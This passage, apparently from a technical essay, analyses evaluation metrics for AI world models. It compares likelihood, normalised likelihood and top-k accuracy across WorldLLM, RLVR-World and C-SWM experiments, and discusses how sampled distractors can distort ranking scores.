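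| O-Ideal | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| O-Curriculum | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| O-Hardest | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RL-ALPEXP | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-LogP | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| RL-ALP | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Standing is not in the table because its scores did not vary between runs. None of the baseline's scores varied either, since its prompt is the same every time.

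There are three large-herbivore transitions, so a run can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 on that type. RL-LogP's mean of 0.29 and standard deviation of 0.42 are consistent with just one set of results, in which two runs got all three transitions right, one got one right and five got none.

O-Curriculum got 13 of its 24 attempts on this type right, and RL-LogP got 7. Their means differ by 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.23, so the difference could easily be luck. Most scores in the harder columns are similarly unstable. Of the 22 scores above zero across Holding 2 and the three growing types, 15 have a standard deviation larger than the mean.

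More runs would better show how much the hypotheses vary, but every run would still use the same three test transitions. More transitions would help, and they should be easy to collect, since the game can produce as many as an experimenter wants.

Levy and colleagues rightly report each type separately, because a model that got every Standing transition right and failed everything else would still average 71% over all 168 transitions. RL-ALP's hypotheses raise the model's accuracy from 70% to 74% under that average, but lower it from 30% to about 20% if each of the six types counts equally.

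### The same game in different words

Levy and colleagues then repeated the test with the reworded version of the game, which has the same rules. They adapted the prompts to the new wording but kept the hypotheses the Scientist had written in the original runs, to see whether they would carry over.

On Holding 2 and all three growing types, every model that relied on hypotheses scored 0.00, with no variation between runs. Seven Experimenters with eight runs each make 1,568 attempts at those 28 transitions, and none succeeded. The baseline without hypotheses also scored zero on them. Only the two easiest types still separate the models:

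| | Standing, original | Standing, reworded | Holding 1, original | Holding 1, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 0.82 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| O-Random | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| O-Ideal | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| O-Curriculum | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| O-Hardest | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| RL-ALPEXP | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| RL-LogP | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
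| RL-ALP | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that the models with hypotheses do no better here than the baseline, which has none. That is true for the growing types, where every model scores zero, and for Holding 1, where the baseline scores highest. On Standing, however, all seven models with hypotheses have a higher mean than the baseline. RL-ALP, which had the weakest results in the original game, has the highest mean.

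They think the transfer was poor because the Scientist filled its hypotheses with example transitions, which no longer matched the way the game was written. They put this down partly to Phi-3-mini's limited ability as a Scientist. In preliminary trials, the system accepted hypotheses from a larger model, Phi-4, more often. They also suggest favouring shorter sets of hypotheses, which might push the Scientist towards general rules.

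The baseline had no hypotheses, so outdated examples can't explain why its score on Standing fell from 0.82 to 0.28, below the 50–60% that guessing would score in the reconstructed room. Walking to an object still had exactly the same effect as before. "The water is beneath you" is an odd way to report that someone has walked over to some water, and the model may have assigned it a low probability. Whatever the reason, the new wording alone lowered the baseline's score by 54 percentage points on the easiest type of transition, three times as much as the hypotheses had raised it there in the original game.

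## Likelihood and top-3 accuracy compared on the same models

Levy and colleagues also measured the likelihood their models assigned to the true next states in the same 168 test transitions. On several types of transition, likelihood improved greatly while top-3 accuracy stayed near zero or fell.

They summarise likelihood with a coverage score, which averages over the whole run:

coverage = 1 − average over rounds of (log-likelihood with that round's hypotheses / log-likelihood without hypotheses)

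A score of 0 means that the hypotheses made no difference on average, and a negative score means that they made the true next states less likely. The maximum is 1, which a model reaches if it is always certain of the true next state. A score of 0.50 means that the hypotheses halved the log-likelihood's distance from zero, for example from −20 to an average of −10, which makes the true next state about 22,000 times as probable.

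On Holding 1, hypotheses improved the likelihood with all seven Experimenters. Top-3 accuracy fell with all seven, from 1.00 to between 0.20 and 0.94. Three other cases show how far apart the two scores can be:

| Type and Experimenter | Coverage | Top-3 without hypotheses | Top-3 with hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding 2, O-Ideal | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grow small herbivore, RL-LogP | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
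| Grow plant, RL-ALP | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

RL-LogP's 0.02 is one success in 48 attempts.

The two scores don't measure quite the same hypotheses, because coverage averages over 400 rounds and top-3 accuracy uses only the last accepted set. A model could have predicted small herbivores well in the middle of a run and worse by the end. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting is possible, since the Scientist sees only the latest 150 transitions.

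Timing does not explain the results for the four scripted Experimenters. Levy and colleagues also tracked the log-likelihood round by round, and they report that hypotheses from these four always improved on the baseline, for every type of transition. O-Ideal's final hypotheses therefore made the Holding 2 lines more likely, but the model never ranked one in the top three. The scripted Experimenters' losses on Holding 1 also came despite higher likelihood. The RL-LogP result is less secure, because Levy and colleagues do not say the same of the Experimenters that learn from rewards.

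### Splitting the log-likelihood in two

The true next state is always one of the valid ones. Its probability is therefore the probability that the model writes any valid next state, multiplied by the true state's share of that probability. In logarithms:

log P(true) = log P(valid) + log P(true | valid)

P(valid) is the sum of the model's probabilities for all N candidate texts. P(true | valid) is P(true) divided by that sum. Both depend on the state and action in the prompt, which the formula leaves out to save space.

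Only the second term relates to the ranking. Dividing every candidate's probability by the same total leaves their order unchanged, so a model can improve the first term by any amount without raising the true state's rank.

Suppose the player in the potato room is standing on some water with empty hands and picks up the water. The table gives invented probabilities for the six valid next states, before and after someone adds hypotheses that mostly describe walking.

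| Candidate next state | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In your inventory, there is the water (true) | 0.0050 | 0.050 |
| You are standing on the water | 0.0020 | 0.120 |
| You are standing on the potato seed | 0.0010 | 0.080 |
| You are standing on the pea seed | 0.0010 | 0.070 |
| You are standing on the baby cow | 0.0005 | 0.045 |
| You are standing on the baby rhinoceros | 0.0005 | 0.035 |
| Total, P(valid) | 0.0100 | 0.400 |

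The true line has become ten times as probable, but it has dropped from first place to fourth, so a top-3 test would now count it as a failure. The identity shows where the gain came from:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| log P(valid) | −4.61 | −0.92 | +3.69 |
| log P(true \| valid) | −0.69 | −2.08 | −1.39 |
| log P(true) | −5.30 | −3.00 | +2.30 |

WorldLLM would accept these hypotheses because it scores them by the bottom row. Something similar may have happened with RL-ALP, which collected almost entirely walking data and had the largest drop on Holding 1.

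### Learning the format without learning the answer

Multiple-choice exams for language models have the same structure as the ranking test, with the answer options as the candidate set. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) measured the total probability six models gave to the options (equivalent to P(valid)) and compared it with how often the correct option ranked first.

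One experiment separated the two terms almost completely. The models first received only the answer options for questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. This showed them what an answer should look like, and the total probability of the options rose from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy rose by only about six percentage points. Adding the question then helped the models choose among the options, raising accuracy by about twelve points and the total probability by only about three.

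Sometimes a higher total came with lower accuracy. Across different prompts on MMLU, the correlation between the two was −0.84 for both GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, older models trained only to predict the next token. It was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which were further trained to follow instructions. These results show that an experimenter can't infer one term from the other. They don't imply that a better grasp of the format should hurt Phi-3-mini, which was also trained to follow instructions.

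### What fine-tuning did differently

Levy and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Phi-3-mini on the transitions that RL-LogP had collected, and this copy scored 1.00 on every type. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the copy needs no hypotheses in its prompt.

In the case where the player grows a plant, fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the correct outcome and considerably lowered those of all the other possible outcomes. Hypotheses raised the log-likelihood of every outcome, whichever Experimenter had collected the data.

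Levy and colleagues attribute this to the methods' aims. They say fine-tuning widens the gap between the correct outcome and the others, while WorldLLM raises the likelihood of the correct outcome regardless of the others. But their fine-tuning objective also only maximised the likelihood of the true next state, with no term for the other outcomes.

The identity suggests another explanation. Log P(valid) can't rise above zero, so once the model almost always writes valid lines, it can only raise log P(true) further by taking probability away from the other valid candidates. Fine-tuning can adjust all the weights over many examples and may well have reached that point. A page of hypotheses may have stopped well short of it, when the model could still gain by taking probability from invalid lines. If so, optimizing likelihood does eventually improve the ranking, but a system that stops early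 mostly learns the format.

Levy and colleagues report that when hypotheses raised the likelihood of all outcomes, the correct one stayed more likely than the others. This doesn't fit with the top-3 accuracy on growing plants, which was 0.18 with O-Random's hypotheses and 0.03 with RL-ALP's.

This could be because the likelihood comparison averages all outcomes of the same type. Suppose the growth line has a log-likelihood of −6 and the five walking lines have −4, −4, −5, −14 and −14. The walking lines average −8.2, so growth looks more likely than walking, but three of the walking lines are more likely than the growth line, so it misses the top three. A narrow beam or renormalising after each mask could also be responsible.

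### The fine-tuned model in the reworded game

Levy and colleagues expected natural-language hypotheses to carry over to new situations better than fine-tuning. They tested this with the reworded version of the game.

| Top-3 accuracy | Standing | Holding 1 | Holding 2 | Grow plant | Grow small | Grow large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, original wording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
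| Fine-tuned, reworded | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| No hypotheses, reworded | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guessing in the reconstructed room | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43–0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43–0.50 | 0.60–0.75 |

The fine-tuned model did better than every prompted one on Standing and on all three growing types, so the expectation was wrong in this case. Its most impressive score is 0.67 on large herbivores, where every prompted model scored zero. But guessing would score about the same if the reconstruction in the previous section is right. The 0.67 also comes from just three test transitions, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between runs. Standing is the only type on which the model clearly beats guessing.

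Fine-tuning made Phi-3-mini worse on Holding 1. The original model scored 0.85 with the new wording, while the fine-tuned copy scored 0.24, lower than any of the prompted models.

When the player grows a plant in the reworded game, the fine-tuned model gives all the possible outcomes very low log-likelihoods, with the correct type slightly higher on average. This is expected of a model that has learned to write "You are standing on" and now has to score "beneath you". The first term of the identity drops sharply, and a likelihood score would mostly reflect that drop. It would not show whether the model can still predict which outcome follows from which action.

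### When a large enough share guarantees a place in the top k

Likelihood and top-k accuracy are related, although they can disagree. If the true next state has more than 1/(k + 1) of the total probability of the valid next states, it must be in the top k.

To prove this, call the true state's share q and suppose that the true state is not in the top k. Then at least k other candidates have shares of q or more, so together with the true state they have a total share of at least (k + 1)q. If q is greater than 1/(k + 1), this total is greater than 1, which is impossible because the shares of all the candidates add up to 1.

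If the true state's share of the probability among valid states is above 50%, it must rank first, and if its share is above 25%, it must rank in the top three. The model's original probability for the true state is never larger than this share, so an original probability above 25%, or a log-likelihood above about −1.39, also guarantees a top-3 success. This assumes that the program ranks the candidates by their exact probabilities.

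The converse is false, because a true state in the top k can have a very small share. Here are two possible sets of shares for seven candidates:

| | True state | The other six | Rank of the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.02 | 0.90, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 |
| Second set | 0.24 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 | 4 |

The first model assigns 90% probability to a false state and still passes the top-3 test, while the second assigns the true state twelve times as much probability as the first does and fails. When the true state's probability is below the threshold, whether it ranks in the top k depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other states.

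*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about exam questions with four options. A correct option with a probability of 0.4 ranks first if the other three share the remaining 0.6 equally, but second if one of them gets all of it.

The threshold also gives a bound for a whole test. Let L be the average of −log P(true | valid) over the test transitions. Each failure adds at least log(k + 1) to the sum behind that average, so

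top-k accuracy ≥ 1 − L / log(k + 1)

With k = 3 and L = 0.5, top-3 accuracy must be at least 64%. However, a model with perfect top-3 accuracy can have an arbitrarily large L.

### The case for likelihood

Likelihood has looked like the worse measure so far, but unlike top-k accuracy, it is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score.

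The logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome is a strictly proper rule. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities q and a model reports p, the expected score falls short of the best possible one by

Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(s)]

where the sum is over all possible next states s. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if p and q are identical.

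Suppose the description of the room leaves out what the player is standing on, and the player picks it up. In 70% of such cases it is water, and in the other 30% it is a potato seed. These are the expected scores of three models that know it must be one or the other:

| Probability the model gives to water | Expected log-likelihood | Expected top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.69 | 70% |
| 0.70 | −0.61 | 70% |
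| 0.99 | −1.39 | 70% |

Log-likelihood is highest for a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies. Top-1 accuracy can't distinguish the three models. It is proper, because no forecast scores better on average than an honest one, which ranks the most frequent outcome first. It is not strictly proper, because any forecast with the same first choice scores equally well. A planner has to distinguish a 30% risk of ending up with a seed instead of water from a 1% risk to decide whether to take it.

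Likelihood also needs no candidate set. Experimenters can therefore calculate it for a web page or a conversation, where nobody could list every possible next state, and they can't inflate the score by choosing easy distractors.

Likelihood also reflects small improvements. If the probability of the true state rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the state may still rank last, but its log-likelihood increases by 6.9.

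Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much of this sensitivity a ranking loses. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked, for each question, how closely each score followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. After they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy followed computation even less closely.

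A smooth measure is useful for forecasting, but some of its smoothness comes from the part of the score that the ranking test is designed to remove. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options typically rise together as models get more training. The probabilities of the hypotheses in Playground-Text also rose together. A score that closely tracks training computation may therefore reflect the model's growing familiarity with how answers are written.

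### Training a world model for accuracy

Likelihood may be only a stand-in for correct predictions. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly to make correct predictions. The model writes several predictions for each transition, a program compares them with the true next state, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. They argue that likelihood is poorly matched to the purpose of a world model and encourages faults such as repetition.

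Their main test with language used 2,954 transitions from 31 text games. The model describes what has changed in the game as structured data, and a prediction counts as correct only if the state, reward and task-completion signal are all correct. The model generates its answer freely, without a list of candidates, and is scored by exact match.

Two small models were first fine-tuned on correct answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then trained with reinforcement learning. The binary reward is 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 otherwise. A second version of the reward also gives partial credit for each property the model gets right.

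| Accuracy | Nothing changed | Something changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, original | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| 1.5B model, fine-tuned | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| 1.5B model, binary reward | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| 1.5B model, partial credit | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| 7B model, original | 46.90% | 5.53% | 29.92% |
| 7B model, fine-tuned | 65.94% | 31.32% | 51.76% |
| 7B model, binary reward | 83.08% | 40.33% | 65.53% |
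| GPT-4 | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

The 1.5B and 7B models have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model slightly outperforms GPT-4 overall, though GPT-4 is better at predicting changes.

The fine-tuned and rewarded models are hard to compare directly because they were trained on different data. For the 1.5B model, the fine-tuning data were 4,237 answers from DeepSeek-R1, all for transitions in which something changed, as Wu and colleagues explain in their appendix. The reinforcement learning data also included transitions in which nothing changed, which make up about 59% of the test and account for about 85% of the 1.5B model's overall gain from the binary reward. So part of the improvement may come from showing the model that actions sometimes do nothing. The gain of 8.9 percentage points on transitions with a change is better evidence for the training method, although the difference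 in data may affect that result too.

They also trained a 1.5B model to predict changes to web pages, using the F1 score as the reward. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicts. It rose from 49.94% to 65.11%. A web agent that used the model to compare possible actions completed 14.29% of its tasks, up from 12.06%.

The strongest evidence comes from video. After long training on likelihood, a model that predicted what a robot's camera would see next scored 14.8 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where lower is better. Another 150,000 steps of likelihood training lowered the score only to 14.5. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning lowered it to 13.4 and cut the share of predictions that got stuck repeating a frame from 48.6% to 9.9%. Wu and colleagues think the repetition arose because about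 a fifth of the tokens in each frame match the previous frame, which makes copying an easy shortcut.

### What accuracy training gives up

A model that samples its answers receives the binary reward with probability P(true), so training on that reward raises the average of P(true), while likelihood training raises the average of log P(true). Raising P(true) from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood, the same as raising it from 0.1 to 1, but the first change adds 0.009 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.9.

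Accuracy training is a poor way to start because the original 1.5B model predicted changes correctly only 0.08% of the time. Wu and colleagues sampled five answers per transition. If each answer had that chance of being right, only about one group in 250 would contain a correct answer to reinforce. They therefore fine-tuned the model first.

P(true) is also not a proper score. In the water and potato seed example, a model that gives water a probability p has an expected score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. P(true) therefore favours a model that is certain of water over one that gives it the correct probability of 0.7.

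The video experiments may show this kind of effect. Wu and colleagues found that a single prediction from the rewarded model beat the best of five from the original, but with 100 samples the original overtook the rewarded model. The rewarded model may have concentrated on fewer possibilities, so extra samples added less.

Whether this is a fair trade depends on how the model is used. The rewarded model is better for a program that acts on a single prediction, while the original is more useful for sampling many futures to find out what could go wrong. Neither result directly favours top-3 accuracy, because Wu and colleagues rewarded the quality of generated predictions, not their rank among valid alternatives.

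### Likelihood normalised over the candidates

The second term of the identity is itself a useful score. For each test transition, the experimenter adds up the original probabilities of all the candidates, divides the true state's probability by the total, and takes the logarithm. The average over all n transitions is

normalised log-likelihood = (1/n) Σ log P(true | valid)

Unlike renormalising after each token, this divides only once, over the complete texts.

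| | Log-likelihood | Normalised over the candidates | Top-k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a candidate set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Improves if all candidates become equally more probable | Yes | No | No |
| Responds to the margin between candidates | Partly | Yes | No |
| Strictly proper | Yes | Yes, among the candidates | No |
| Score of a model that gives every candidate the same probability | Depends on P(valid) | −log N | k/N |

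In the example where the player picks up the water, this score falls from −0.69 to −2.08, a decline that log-likelihood doesn't show. The size of the drop also indicates how serious the damage is, whereas top-3 accuracy only registers a failure. Assigning equal probabilities to the six candidates would give −1.79, so the model went from scoring better than a uniform guess to scoring worse.

Like the ranking, the score depends on which candidates the experimenter includes, and the length and wording of their texts can still affect it. One very confident mistake can also dominate the average. As an alternative, Schaeffer and colleagues use the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the candidates' shares. It is also strictly proper, and no single transition can add more than 2 to it.

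Normalising over the valid states also hides how much probability the model gave them in total. A model can give the true state 90% of the valid probability while giving all the valid states together one part in a million. It is therefore best to report log P(valid) as well, which adds to the normalised log-likelihood to give the ordinary log-likelihood.

P(valid) also helps when one state can be worded in several ways. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that if the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 and all the candidates total 0.90, only 0.10 is left for every other text. Even if all of that belonged to other wordings of the second candidate, its total would be only 0.45, still below 0.55.

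Levy and colleagues could also have used this score inside WorldLLM, not just in the final test. If the system accepted hypotheses for raising log P(true | valid), it would no longer reward them for helping the model match the game's writing style. With about six candidates per transition, each proposal would require roughly six times as much scoring, though the program could reuse its computation for the shared prompt. They have not tried this, so we don't know whether Phi-3-mini could write hypotheses that pass the stricter test.

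## Candidates drawn at random: how their number and difficulty change the score

Playground-Text allows only a handful of next states, so an experimenter can list them all. Most environments allow too many to list, for example when the state is a camera image. Experimenters then often compare the true next state with states drawn at random from stored experience. The score depends on how many states they draw and how easy those are to tell from the true one.

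### Ranking a predicted image by distance

Kipf and colleagues adapted this test from link prediction for use on world models. In their model, C-SWM (contrastively-trained structured world model), an encoder turns an image into a few short lists of numbers, ideally one for each object. A second network uses these lists and the action to predict how each list will change. Adding the changes to the lists gives the predicted next state, which is a point in the same space as the encoded images. The model outputs this point and does not assign probabilities.

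To score a prediction, they encode the image that actually followed and a set of reference images from the store. The prediction's rank depends on how many reference states are closer to the true next state than the prediction is. If none are closer, the prediction counts as a top-1 success.

This differs slightly from asking which candidate is closest to the prediction. Suppose that on a line the true state is at 0, the prediction at 3 and a reference state at 5. The prediction succeeds under their definition because it is closer to the true state than the reference state is. It would fail under the other rule because it is 2 away from the reference state and 3 away from the true state.

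Training uses a similar comparison. It pulls the prediction towards the true next state and pushes away a random state from the store if it comes within a set distance. Without the push, the encoder could put every image at the same point, and every prediction would match the true next state exactly.

Such an encoder would also make every candidate tie, so its score would depend on the rule for ties. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods*, found several different rules for ties in published code.

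### Why not measure the error in pixels?

Pixel error gives little weight to a bullet in an Atari game, which covers a few pixels but can determine what happens next, and much more to a static background that has no effect. Kipf and colleagues therefore avoided training on it and argued against using it for evaluation.

They trained separate networks to turn the predictions of C-SWM and a rival model back into images. The rival made clear mistakes that grew over time, but it often had several objects in the right place after many steps. Yet its pixel error was several orders of magnitude larger than C-SWM's. They thought ranking was a fairer measure than pixel error, since it gave the rival 98.7% for predictions one step ahead.

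Ten steps ahead, however, the rival model scores only 6.5% on the same ranking, which is little evidence that it often gets several objects right. Top-1 accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct state if another candidate is closer.

### One step and ten steps ahead

The baselines in this table are autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. The AE is a plain autoencoder, and the VAE adds a constraint on how the compressed values are distributed. In the two grid worlds, five objects move around a board of 25 squares. The last environment simulates three bodies attracting each other by gravity. To predict ten steps ahead, each model uses its own earlier predictions as input and receives no new images.

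| Top-1 accuracy (%) | C-SWM, 1 step | AE, 1 step | VAE, 1 step | C-SWM, 10 steps | AE, 10 steps | VAE, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes (grid world) | 100 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 99.9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 3D blocks (grid world) | 99.9 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 99.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Pong | 36.5 | 23.8 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Space Invaders | 48.5 | 40.2 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Three bodies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 23.6 |

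The scores are averages over four runs. For the Atari games, the table gives the best of three versions of C-SWM, which differ in how many objects they can represent.

The VAE scores 1.4% in 2D shapes and 1.0% in Pong when predicting ten steps ahead. These scores look about equally bad, but we need to know how many candidates there were to compare them properly.

### Working out the number of candidates

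Kipf and colleagues define their scores in an appendix but do not give the number of candidates there. Their test data contain 100 episodes for each Atari game, 1,000 for the three-body system and 10,000 for each grid world. If every episode contributes one candidate, these are the values of N.

The VAE's Atari scores support this. With 100 candidates, guessing earns a top-1 accuracy of 1.0% and a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 5.19%, using the exact formula in PyKEEN. These are the VAE's scores:

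| | Top-1, 1 step | Top-1, 5 steps | Top-1, 10 steps | MRR, 1 step | MRR, 5 steps | MRR, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Space Invaders | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

So the VAE did no better than guessing on either game. Its scores varied less between runs than independent guesses would have, with a standard error that mostly rounds to zero. The model may have made nearly the same prediction whatever image it received.

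*The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (Biza, van der Pol and Kipf, 2021) confirms the count of 100 candidates, describing the Atari test as picking out the correct state from 99 others.

For the grid worlds, N = 10,000 is still an inference, but N = 100 would not fit the results well. A version of C-SWM trained to reconstruct images had an MRR of 2.6% ten steps ahead in 2D shapes, half of what random guessing would give with 100 candidates. If there were 10,000 candidates, guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.01%, and the VAE's 1.4% in 2D shapes would be 140 times better than that. The VAE's 1.0% in Pong is no better than guessing among 100 candidates.

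### Copying the current state could score 97%

A model could also do well in the grid worlds without predicting any change. If it locates every object correctly and submits the current state as its prediction of the next one, it will be almost right, because at most one object moves by one square in each step.

A random state would be at least as close to the true next state as the copied one only if it matched the true state or differed from it by a single move. With five objects and four directions, there are at most 21 such states, counting the true one. The board has about 6.4 million states, so the chance that any of 9,999 random ones is among those 21 is about 3%. Copying would therefore score about 97% or more.

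That makes the one-step scores of 91% to 100% in the grid worlds much less impressive. The scores show that the models can recognise a board, but they are weak evidence that the models can predict what an action does. Kipf and colleagues did not include copying among their baselines.

The ten-step scores are more informative because several objects have usually moved by then, and some of the 9,999 random boards are likely to be closer to the true one than the starting board is. C-SWM still scored 99.9%, so it must have learned how the objects move.

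### The choice of training states changes what the model learns

When Biza and colleagues made two of the five objects immovable, C-SWM's top-1 accuracy ten steps ahead in 2D shapes fell from almost 100% to 14%, averaged over 20 runs. They found that the model represented the two fixed objects and had stopped following the others.

Biza and colleagues suggest that training made it too easy to tell states apart. The random states that C-SWM learns to push away nearly always come from other episodes, where the two fixed objects are in different places, so the positions of those objects are enough to distinguish the states. When the researchers drew half of the random states from the same episode, the score rose to 96%.

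A model with this failure, which captures only the positions of the two fixed objects, would score 92% with N = 100 candidates and 6% with N = 10,000. The objects can occupy the board in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, and the model has to choose at random among the candidates that share the true arrangement. There are about 17 of these among 10,000 candidates, but among 100 the true state is usually the only one.

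### More varied test data made the ranking easier

The original Atari episodes all began near the start of a game, so many of the images were alike. Biza and colleagues collected new data from episodes that started at varied points. With three object slots, C-SWM's ten-step accuracy rose from 9% to 51% in Pong and from 17% to 96% in Space Invaders, although the researchers had expected the new data to be harder.

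They think the test became easier because the 99 distractors now looked less like the true state. The new training data also had ten times as many episodes, so part of the improvement may come from a better model.

They then added a local test, in which the distractors come from the same episode as the true state. They do not give the number of candidates, but each episode has ten steps, so guessing should score about 10%. These are the results for Space Invaders with five object slots:

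| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Distractors from other episodes | Distractors from the same episode |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, 1 step | 99.8 | 29.4 |
| Half the random states from the same episode, 1 step | 98.3 | 77.9 |
| Original training, 10 steps | 96.4 | 17.5 |
| Half the random states from the same episode, 10 steps | 46.5 | 37.7 |

Ten steps ahead, the first training method scores 50 percentage points higher than the second on one test and 20 points lower on the other. It seems to have taught the model to recognise which game a state came from, but not which moment in that game. Each method scores best against the kind of distractor it used in training, which is a good reason to choose the test's distractors differently from the training states.

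The reversal does not happen everywhere. In Pong, the original training was better on both tests ten steps ahead.

### A random sample can reverse a comparison

The same problem arises in testing recommender systems, which choose films or products for a user. Ranking a whole catalogue is slow, so researchers often rank the item the user actually chose against about a hundred random ones. Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that this sampling can change which of two systems scores higher, even when the scores are averaged over unlimited random draws.

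Suppose an environment has 1,000 possible next states and we test two world models on two transitions. Model A ranks the true state first for one transition and 501st for the other. Model B ranks it 11th for both.

| | Ranks among all 1,000 | Top-1, all candidates | Expected top-1, 99 random distractors | Expected top-1, 9 random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 501 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
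| Model B | 11 and 11 | 0% | 35% | 91% |

Model B always ranks ten wrong states above the true one. A sample of nine distractors usually contains none of those ten, so B is scored as correct. The smaller sample barely raises Model A's score, because in A's bad case half of all the states rank above the true one.

If the true state ranks r among n states, a random distractor ranks above it with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). The true state's rank in a sample is one plus the number of sampled distractors that rank above it. That number has a binomial distribution if the same distractor can be drawn more than once.

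Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, works through a larger case with 10,000 items, three systems and five test cases.

| | Rank of the true item in each case | MRR, all items | MRR, 99 random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

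C has by far the best MRR on the full catalogue and the worst on the sample. The ranking also depends on sample size. From best to worst, it is A, B, C with about 200 distractors and C, A, B with about 500.

Repeating the test with new samples does not help, because the scores are wrong in the same direction each time, though they may agree closely enough to look reliable. With a single distractor, the score depends only on whether the true item ranks above it, so any sensible metric gives the higher score to the system with the better average rank.

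Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling, or correcting for it where that is impossible. One of their corrections estimates the full rank from the rank s in a sample with m distractors:

estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m

If the true state ranks second against 99 distractors from our environment with 1,000 states, its estimated rank among all the states is about 11. If it ranks first, the estimate is 1, although its full rank could easily be 5. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) found major gaps in the early corrections and derived another estimator. All these methods assume that the experimenter knows n and draws the distractors uniformly.

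A complete list of valid next states avoids the problem, since nothing is left to sampling.

### Correcting for chance

For top-k accuracy, the chance correction mentioned earlier is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score. In the reconstructed potato room, which has seven valid next states, O-Ideal's 0.94 on growing plants becomes about 0.90, and the 0.00 without hypotheses becomes −0.75.

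The idea came from Berrendorf and colleagues, who applied it to the average rank. They studied entity alignment, which matches entries in one database to entries in another. The candidates usually come from the test set, so a smaller test set makes the task easier. Earlier researchers had trained on more and more of the data, tested on what was left, and concluded from the improving scores that extra training data helped. Berrendorf and colleagues showed that scores improve as the test set shrinks even when the model stays the same. C-SWM's scores would also improve with a smaller test set if every test episode supplies one candidate.

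Hoyt and colleagues extended the correction to top-k accuracy and MRR. In one comparison, a link-prediction model called TuckER had a higher MRR on a database of 14 entities than on one of 40,559, but after the correction it did better on the larger database.

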